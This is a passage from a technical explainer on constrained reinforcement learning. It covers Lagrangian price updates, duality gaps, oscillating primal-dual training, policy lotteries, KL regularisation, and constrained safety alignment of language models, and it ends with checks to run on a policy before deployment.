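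The proof combines two policies by following each for a share of the random outcomes within every day. The expected cost of each day is then the weighted average of its expected costs under the two policies. Conditional value at risk is convex in these daily costs, so the combined policy's risk is at most the weighted average of the two policies' risks. The theorem requires the randomness within a day to be non-atomic, Slater's condition to hold, and the agent to be able to combine any two policies in this way. It holds for every convex risk measure, but it gives no guarantee for individual choices, half of which incur the cost in this example.

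*Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) reports a zero duality gap under "rather standard assumptions" for problems that apply the risk measure directly to each outcome. The counterexample by Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis has this form and meets the usual assumptions, so the result does not hold without the averaging step.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies conditional value at risk to single steps, weighted by the occupancy measure. Fixing the threshold changes only the reward and cost of each step, so the state does not have to record history, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives a zero duality gap. The search over thresholds finds the true optimum if Slater's condition holds for every threshold in a range that includes the best one. The paper leaves open whether full duality holds without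 conditions. The 10 per cent example shows that it does not, because an agent that faces the same choice at every step has the same gap of 0.45 per step.

A limit on the cost of the worst steps can miss a concentration of cost in a few runs. Suppose each run has ten equally weighted steps. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step in 10 per cent of runs, and another incurs a cost of 1 at exactly one step in every run. The worst 10 per cent of steps have a mean cost of 1 under both policies, but the worst 10 per cent of runs have a mean total cost of 10 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

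In tests on four simulated navigation tasks, agents trained with this method had no safety cost, while unconstrained agents had average costs between 38 and 207. Reward fell on three of the tasks, from 24.3 to 2.6 in the worst case, and rose on the fourth. Each cost is an average over only ten runs, so even a policy that incurs costs in a quarter of its runs could have had an average of zero. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each change to the price or the threshold requires an approximately optimal policy.

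### The probability of an accident during a run

A joint chance constraint limits the probability of at least one accident during a run. Under a lottery over policies, this probability is the weighted average of the policies' accident probabilities. But the limit is not yet a CMDP constraint, because a CMDP adds up costs from separate steps, whereas here an unsafe run counts once, however many of its steps are unsafe.

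The designer could limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the probability of an accident. This keeps the probability of an accident within the same limit, but it can be far too strict. If every accident leads to 20 unsafe steps, a limit of 0.1 on the expected number allows accidents in only 0.5 per cent of runs.

Adding a memory state solves the problem exactly. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a flag that starts at 1 and changes to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 when the flag changes, the total cost of a run is 1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the accident probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) solves problems of this kind as linear programs. For peak costs, the memory state must instead record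 the highest cost so far, as in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021).

In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) extend the method to runs that never end. They need a policy under which the chance of a first accident falls quickly enough over time, because an agent with a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident at each step will eventually have one. They discount rewards but not accidents, so they also record the current discount factor in the state. They mix policies, as in the lottery principle, to prove that the duality gap is zero. Their printed version of Slater's condition loosens the limit, but the proof needs a policy that stays below the original limit.

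They also state that their price-adjustment algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. This cannot be true in general. In the earlier one-step example with a budget of 0.3, if the cost represents an accident, no deterministic policy within the limit is optimal. The proof assumes that the accident probability converges as the price does, but in this example it can keep switching between 0 and 1.

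### Robots that give up

An accident limit can also encourage deliberate failure. For example, a delivery robot that must reach its target in at least 60 per cent of runs, using as little effort as possible, can save effort by standing still in the other 40 per cent. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* by minimising effort only over successful runs.

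Besides the safety flag, their method records the effort so far in the state and lets the controller decide after the last step whether the run counts. A run that doesn't count contributes neither to the 60 per cent nor to the effort. At a price of λ per missing success, the controller counts a successful run if it took less effort than λ. If every successful run had to count, the robot could lower its total by deliberately failing in high-effort runs.

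Schmid and colleagues assume that the requirement is achievable, the action set is compact, the safe set is closed, effort is continuous and never negative, and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. Their main theorem proves that an optimal policy exists for the enlarged problem and also solves the original one. Although the theorem is titled "Strong Duality", the zero gap follows from the lottery principle if effort is bounded and some policy exceeds the required success rate, since effort and success rate both enter the problem as expectations.

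They tested the method on a simulated robot with noisy movement and steering, using 1,000 runs per policy on each of four maps. Dynamic programming produced these results:

| Map | Effort, all runs: standard | Effort, all runs: new | Effort, successful runs: standard | Effort, successful runs: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 12.53 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 11.39 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
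| Zigzag | 8.47 | 10.16 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 5.93 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The standard method used less effort overall, but mainly because its failed runs used almost none, at most 0.96 on average. The new method reduced the effort of successful runs by 1 to 24 per cent. Solving the problem at one price took 80 to 110 seconds. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes in total and found a better policy only on the simple map. On the map with a slit, it never learned to use the shortcut.

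Schmid and colleagues also bound the safety lost by replacing continuous positions with a grid. The loss is at most the product of the number of steps, the area of the safe set, the size of a grid cell, and a constant for how sharply the transition probabilities change. For the noise and grid in their experiments, this bound is several thousand, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The evidence that these policies meet the limit therefore comes from the simulated runs.

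The results on a separate map with a slit also show how sensitive the success rate is to the price. At prices of 14, 16, 18 and 20, the robot succeeded in 46, 47, 64 and 96 per cent of runs. Raising the price from 18 to 20 also increased the average effort of successful runs from 14.61 to 16.99.

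## Training with prices and checking the trained policy

Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so most methods adjust it while the policy trains. The usual procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the priced reward, r(s, a) − λc(s, a).
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost C.
3. Change the price from λ to max{λ + η(C − b), 0}, where η is a step size.

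The price rises when the cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Since b − C is the slope of the dual function at λ, the last step moves the price downhill towards the dual value. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because the policy is the primal variable and the price is the dual variable. The method needs only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it can oscillate.

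### Why the policy oscillates

Take the one-step example again (risky action: reward 10, cost 1; safe action: reward 4, cost 0; budget: 0.3). Suppose that training solves the priced problem exactly in each round, the step size is 1 and the price starts at 5.95:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5.95 | 6.65 | 6.35 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 6.45 | 6.15 | 5.85 | 6.55 | 6.25 |
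| Action | risky | safe | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe |

In round 11 the price is 5.95 again and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, the average cost is 0.3 and the average reward is 5.8, as they should be. But a designer who stops after round 8 deploys a policy that always takes the risky action. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 6, but the policy still switches completely whenever the price crosses 6.

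The averages come out right for a general reason. Let C_k be the cost in round k, λ_k the price, and B the largest possible value of |C_k − b|.

1. Each update raises the price by at least η(C_k − b). Adding up K rounds shows that the average cost is at most b + (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK), which tends to b if the price stays bounded.
2. A policy that solves its priced problem earns at least P(b) + λ_k(C_k − b), by weak duality.
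3. The update also implies λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k(C_k − b) + η²B². Adding up again shows that the average of λ_k(C_k − b) is at least −ηB²/2 − λ₀²/(2ηK). In the long run, the average reward is therefore at most ηB²/2 below the constrained optimum.

These bounds apply to sums over all of training, where rounds below the budget can offset a round far above it. They do not limit the cost of any single policy, including the last one.

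Most algorithms take a few gradient steps on each priced problem, rather than solving it exactly, and then change the price. The policy and the price therefore keep adjusting to each other. In the one-step example, let x be the probability of the risky action minus 0.3, and let y be the price minus 6. Policy updates raise 5.8 − xy, and price updates lower it. If both take a gradient step of size α at the same time, x becomes x − αy and y becomes y + αx. This multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so the pair spirals away from the solution. With α = 0.1, a small initial distance grows by 64 per cent in 100 steps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the same outward rotation for a general class of problems of this form.

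Changing the price much more slowly than the policy does not solve the problem, although many convergence proofs assume this arrangement. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. When the price changed more slowly than the policy, the price converged but the policy kept jumping between its two extremes. The policy converged when it was the slower of the two, so he recommends changing the policy slowly and the price quickly. However, he found the oscillations and slow progress worrying even in this tiny problem, and he had not seen a complete analysis of the method.

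Control theory offers another way to steady the price. Apart from the floor at zero, the price is the starting price plus η times the sum of all past overruns. It keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is falling quickly, and so it overshoots. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as integral control and adds a proportional term, which responds to the current overrun, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and treats the earlier updates as special cases. Better control can reduce overruns during training, but it does not remove a tie, even if it keeps the price perfectly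 steady.

### Averaging the policies

One remedy is to deploy the average over training, since that average is good. Ding and colleagues prove that after T updates of their primal-dual method, the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation are both of order 1/√T. This order does not depend on the number of states and actions.

Drawing one of the saved policies at random at the start of each run gives exactly their average reward and cost. Averaging their action probabilities in each state generally does not, as in the Work and Repair example, and averaging neural network parameters is not guaranteed to either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that storing every set of parameters is impractical and that finding a compact description of the average policy is itself difficult.

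By the lottery principle, two saved policies can be enough when there is one constraint. Suppose one has cost C₁ above the budget and the other has cost C₂ below it. Drawing the costlier policy with probability

w = (b − C₂)/(C₁ − C₂)

gives an expected cost of exactly b. If both policies are within δ of the best priced value at the same price, weak duality implies that the lottery's reward is within δ of the constrained optimum.

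This remedy is simple and leaves the objective unchanged, but some runs still follow a policy whose own expected cost is above the budget. The remedy therefore suits problems where only the average over many runs matters.

### Keeping the price in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy switch during deployment instead. Their method has separate training and deployment phases:

1. In training, sample many combinations of states and prices, and train a single policy that takes both as input. The aim is a policy that solves the priced problem at every price. The price does not follow the update rule in this phase.
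2. In deployment, start with a price of zero and run the policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch.
3. Raise the price if the cost during the epoch was above the budget, lower it if it was below, and repeat for as long as the agent operates.

The price reflects past overruns. When the agent has exceeded the safety limit, the price rises until the policy switches to more cautious behaviour.

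Their theorem applies to long-run average reward and cost. It assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, that the difference between each step's cost and the budget is bounded, and that the cost measured during an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. The policy must also solve the priced problem at every price that arises. The run's long-run average cost is then within the budget with probability one, and its expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the constrained optimum. This bound on the lost reward comes from the squared-price argument above and is m times as large for m constraints. A variant of the theorem gives the same guarantees for biased measurements if the epochs are long enough.

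In the monitoring problem, where the correct prices make every policy optimal, the trained policy never converged. In one monitored region, it alternated between always staying and always leaving, neither of which solves the problem, but over the whole run the agent spent the required third of its time there. An ordinary primal-dual method also met the requirement on average, but it reacted slowly because it had to relearn the policy after each price change. The price crossed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. When the policy took the price as an input, it switched immediately.

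A larger test required an agent to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. After one million training iterations, the researchers ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The main reward was zero everywhere, so the test shows that the method can satisfy constraints but not how much reward is lost by doing so.

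The guarantee allows many risky actions early on. Suppose the agent in the one-step example acts repeatedly and the price starts at zero. With a step size of 1, the agent takes the risky action nine times before the price passes 6. With a step size of 0.1, it does so 86 times, although the guaranteed limit on the long-run loss in reward falls from 0.245 to 0.0245. Starting near the correct price avoids most of this excess. The method is therefore better suited to costs that can be offset later, such as energy use, than to accidents. Unlike a lottery, it also needs a reliable measurement of cost throughout deployment.

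*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts the price during deployment, but caps it. To set the cap, the researchers tried eight fixed prices from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest price up to which the average return stayed above 75 per cent of its value at a price of zero. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. On the training tasks, the average price peaked at 25 to 46 per cent of its cap and then declined slowly. A cap protects reward, but it removes the guarantee on cost if meeting the budget requires a price above the cap.

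### Adding a curved term to the reward

Regularisation changes the objective so that the priced problem has a single solution. A common choice is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. It is strictly convex in the action probabilities, so in a one-step problem no two policies can tie for the optimum.

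Suppose the reference policy in the one-step example chooses each action half the time and β = 1. At a price of λ, the agent chooses the probability p that maximises

4 + 6p − λp − [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = 6 − λ, so each price selects exactly one probability. For p = 0.3, the price must be

λ = 6 − log(0.3/0.7) = 6.85.

The price is above 6 because it must also offset the reference policy's pull towards 0.5. The constrained optimum is still p = 0.3, so this price passes the selection test. If the price starts at 5.95 with a step size of 1, as before, the probability of the risky action is 0.51 in the first round and 0.32 in the tenth. It then approaches 0.3 instead of cycling.

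The weight β determines how well the policy tolerates errors in the price:

| Weight β | Correct price | Cost if the price is 0.05 too low | Cost if it is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.847 | 0.311 | 0.290 |
| 0.1 | 6.085 | 0.414 | 0.206 |
| 0.01 | 6.008 | 0.985 | 0.003 |

A small weight gives a unique optimum in theory but leaves the policy almost as fragile as without regularisation. It also requires smaller changes in price to avoid oscillation. A large weight is more stable but keeps the policy close to the reference, so in most problems it loses some of the original reward.

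With more than one step, the argument from strict convexity no longer applies directly, because expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that a unique solution still exists if the designer adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a small quadratic term in the price. In the one-step example, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with the uniform reference. The paper's algorithm updates the policy and price together, and its last policy converges. Reaching an error of ε in both reward and cost takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/ε² for the guarantee on averages by Ding and colleagues. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million updates instead of a hundred.

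The same paper gives a method that converges without changing the objective. It uses optimistic updates, which use past gradients to predict the next one. A common version replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. In the spiral above, this change alone makes the distance to the solution shrink by about 39 per cent in 100 steps instead of growing by 64 per cent. The paper proves that its method converges at a geometric rate that depends on the problem.

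Both methods allow a small error in the cost. The designer can remove it by training with a slightly tighter budget. The paper proves that, for the regularised method, the last policy can then satisfy the original constraint exactly. The result is one fixed policy, so this remedy, unlike the previous two, needs no library of policies or price updates during deployment.

### Language models with a harmlessness constraint

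Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score highly under the reward model. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model. If we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, this is a one-step problem like the one just solved, repeated for every prompt.

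Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) added a constraint to this procedure. It trains a reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harm. It then trains the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold, and adjusts the price with a primal-dual method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that training three models takes a lot of memory and computation. It proposes a primal-dual form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

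The constraint limits only the average cost, and costs in this framework can be negative for especially harmless responses. If nine responses each have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of 40, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a threshold of zero despite the very harmful response.

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate the price before training the language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this in four steps, restated here with a cost:

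1. At a price of λ, the best policy has a formula. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. Substituting this formula into the priced problem gives the dual function, which is the average over prompts of β log E[exp((reward − λ(cost − b))/β)]. The expectation E is over responses from the reference model.
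3. This function is convex and smooth, so a standard optimiser can find the best price from one set of scored responses.
4. The language model then trains once, on the reward minus that price times the cost.

In the one-step example with β = 1, the dual function is log(½e^(10−λ) + ½e⁴) + 0.3λ. Its minimum is 5.718, at a price of λ = 6.85. This equals the best reward of 5.8 minus the KL penalty of 0.082, so the duality gap is zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal price and policy are unique if Slater's condition holds and the safety scores vary between responses to the same prompt. With several constraints, the result requires that no combination of the scores depends only on the prompt.

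They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and calculated the price from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight safety targets, the predicted safety improvement closely matched the improvement after training, and the trained models nearly satisfied the constraints. When GPT-4 Turbo, rather than the reward and cost models, judged the responses, the method had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of those compared, including Safe RLHF's released model. However, 128 responses can miss rare ones. A response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, yet it can dominate the exponential average if its reward is high.

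The formula in the first step also assumes that the trained network can represent the ideal policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, point out that one-shot methods are not optimal among the policies the network can represent. Their method alternates between training the language model at the current price and updating the price. They prove that such methods can find an optimal constrained policy up to an error that depends on what the network can represent. The disadvantage is that the model must be trained again after each price update, and Li and colleagues note that the training at each price is only approximate.

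Li and colleagues instead make both updates optimistic. If the optimiser could adjust the probability of every response directly, the last policy and price would approach the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability. For neural networks, the method is guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the error in each update.

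Their small test has two actions, with the probability of the risky one capped at 0.3. The optimistic method converged to this probability, while the ordinary method kept oscillating, even with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary one on both helpfulness and safety. The researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline. They also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so the test could not detect harm that the cost model misses.

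*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies constraints while the model generates a response, without retraining it. The regularised problem also has a unique optimal policy at the optimal price here, but finding that price by the usual iterations would take too much computation at each use.

The KL penalty therefore removes ties and makes the policy respond gradually to small price errors, but it does not correct errors in the reward and cost models. In the one-step example with β = 1, suppose the reward model overestimates the risky action's reward by 0.5. At the old price of 6.85, the agent takes that action with probability 0.41. If the designer recalculates the price using the faulty reward, it rises to 7.35 and the probability returns to 0.3. An error in the cost model is more serious because recalculating the price does not help. If the model gives the risky action a cost of 0.9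 instead of 1, a method that makes the estimated cost equal the budget of 0.3 takes the action with probability one third, so the true cost is 0.33.

Huang and colleagues prove that the trained model's loss in reward is bounded in proportion to the reward model's error, and its constraint violation in proportion to the safety model's error. The theorem assumes that the true optimum also satisfies the constraint under the estimated scores. Both errors are averages over the reference model's responses, but the trained model may favour responses that were rare there. The constants in the bound therefore matter, and a small average error does not by itself guarantee that the trained model's reward loss and violation are small.

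### Fixed and adaptive prices on benchmarks

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compare fixed and adaptive prices on four simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. A small robot has to complete each task while keeping its cost below 25. For each task, they trained agents at many fixed prices, using 10 random seeds and 10 million steps per run, and found the price at which the average cost met the limit.

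This price differed from task to task, and higher prices reduced the return (the total reward). Rewards and costs also have different scales in different tasks, so a price that works in one task can't be reused in another without adjustment. The standard adaptive method matched the best fixed price on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. Agents trained with the adaptive method pursued reward early in training and corrected the cost later, while agents with a fixed price were more cautious throughout.

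An adaptive price should not beat the correct fixed price if training solves each priced problem. If two policies have the same cost, the one that earns more reward also has the higher priced value, so the other cannot be optimal. The higher returns with the adaptive price therefore suggest that training at the fixed price stopped at a worse policy. On one of these tasks, the training curves had not fully converged.

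The study also compared the standard update with one that adds proportional control:

| Task | Best return: standard | Steps over the limit: standard | Best return: with proportional control | Steps over the limit: with proportional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
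| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The percentages cover training after the agent first reached the cost limit. Proportional control made the price steadier on all four tasks, but it reduced overruns on only two. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting with no derivative term, so other settings might do better. Even so, the results show that a steady price is not enough to make a policy safe.

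Across different cost limits, return rose almost linearly with cost. It is unclear whether this holds only for these tasks or for safe navigation more generally. When the trade-off curve is straight, one price fits many budgets, which would help explain why the results were so sensitive to the price.

### Checks before deployment

The designer should first measure the cost of the policy that will be deployed by stopping training, fixing the policy and testing it on new runs. New runs are especially important when the designer has picked the best of many saved policies, as Spoor and colleagues suggest, because a policy can look safe by luck in the runs used to choose it. If deployment uses a lottery or a changing price, the test must include the random draw or the price updates.

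The test also needs enough runs. If 1,000 runs of the one-step example give an average cost of 0.28, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.303, still above the budget of 0.3. With the same average over 1,400 runs, the upper end would be just below 0.3. For a language model, the test should use human reviewers or another judge that played no part in training, because errors in the cost model would otherwise carry over into the measurement.

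Next, the designer should retrain at the same price with several new random seeds and compare both the costs and the priced values, R − λC. If the priced values are similar but the costs differ widely, the priced problem probably has tied or nearly tied optima, as it does at a price of 6 in the one-step example. If the priced values differ, at least some runs have not solved the priced problem. Similar costs suggest that the optimum is unique but do not prove it, because the algorithm may break a tie the same way each time.

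The designer can then vary the budget and check the slope of the reward curve. In the one-step example, the slope is 6 between budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 and again between 0.3 and 0.4, so the same price fits all of these budgets. In the square-root example, where a cost of x brings a reward of √x, the slope falls from 1.06 just below a budget of 0.25 to 0.95 just above it, so the price of 1 fits only that budget. If training used a KL penalty, the designer must subtract the penalty from the reward before comparing the slope with the price. With β = 1, the one-step slopes are then 7.10 and 6.62, and the correct price of 6.85 lies between them.

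If a policy's measured reward lies clearly below the straight line between its neighbours, a lottery over the two neighbouring policies would earn more reward at the same cost. Either the allowed policies have a duality gap or training has not found the best policy. Retraining can help to distinguish the two, and if a gap remains, the designer can use the lottery or an algorithm that does not rely on prices.

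Finally, the designer can use the dual value to judge how much reward the policy loses, but only if training solved the priced problem well. At a price of 3 in the one-step example, the true upper bound is 7.9. If training wrongly returns the safe action, the calculation gives 4 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.9, which is below the constrained optimum of 5.8 and so is not an upper bound. The designer can detect this error by finding any policy that meets the budget and earns more than 4.9. If the designer can show that training came within δ of the best priced value, adding δ to the calculated figure gives a valid bound. The difference between this bound and the deployed policy's reward is then the most reward the policy can be losing, provided the first check has shown that it meets the budget.
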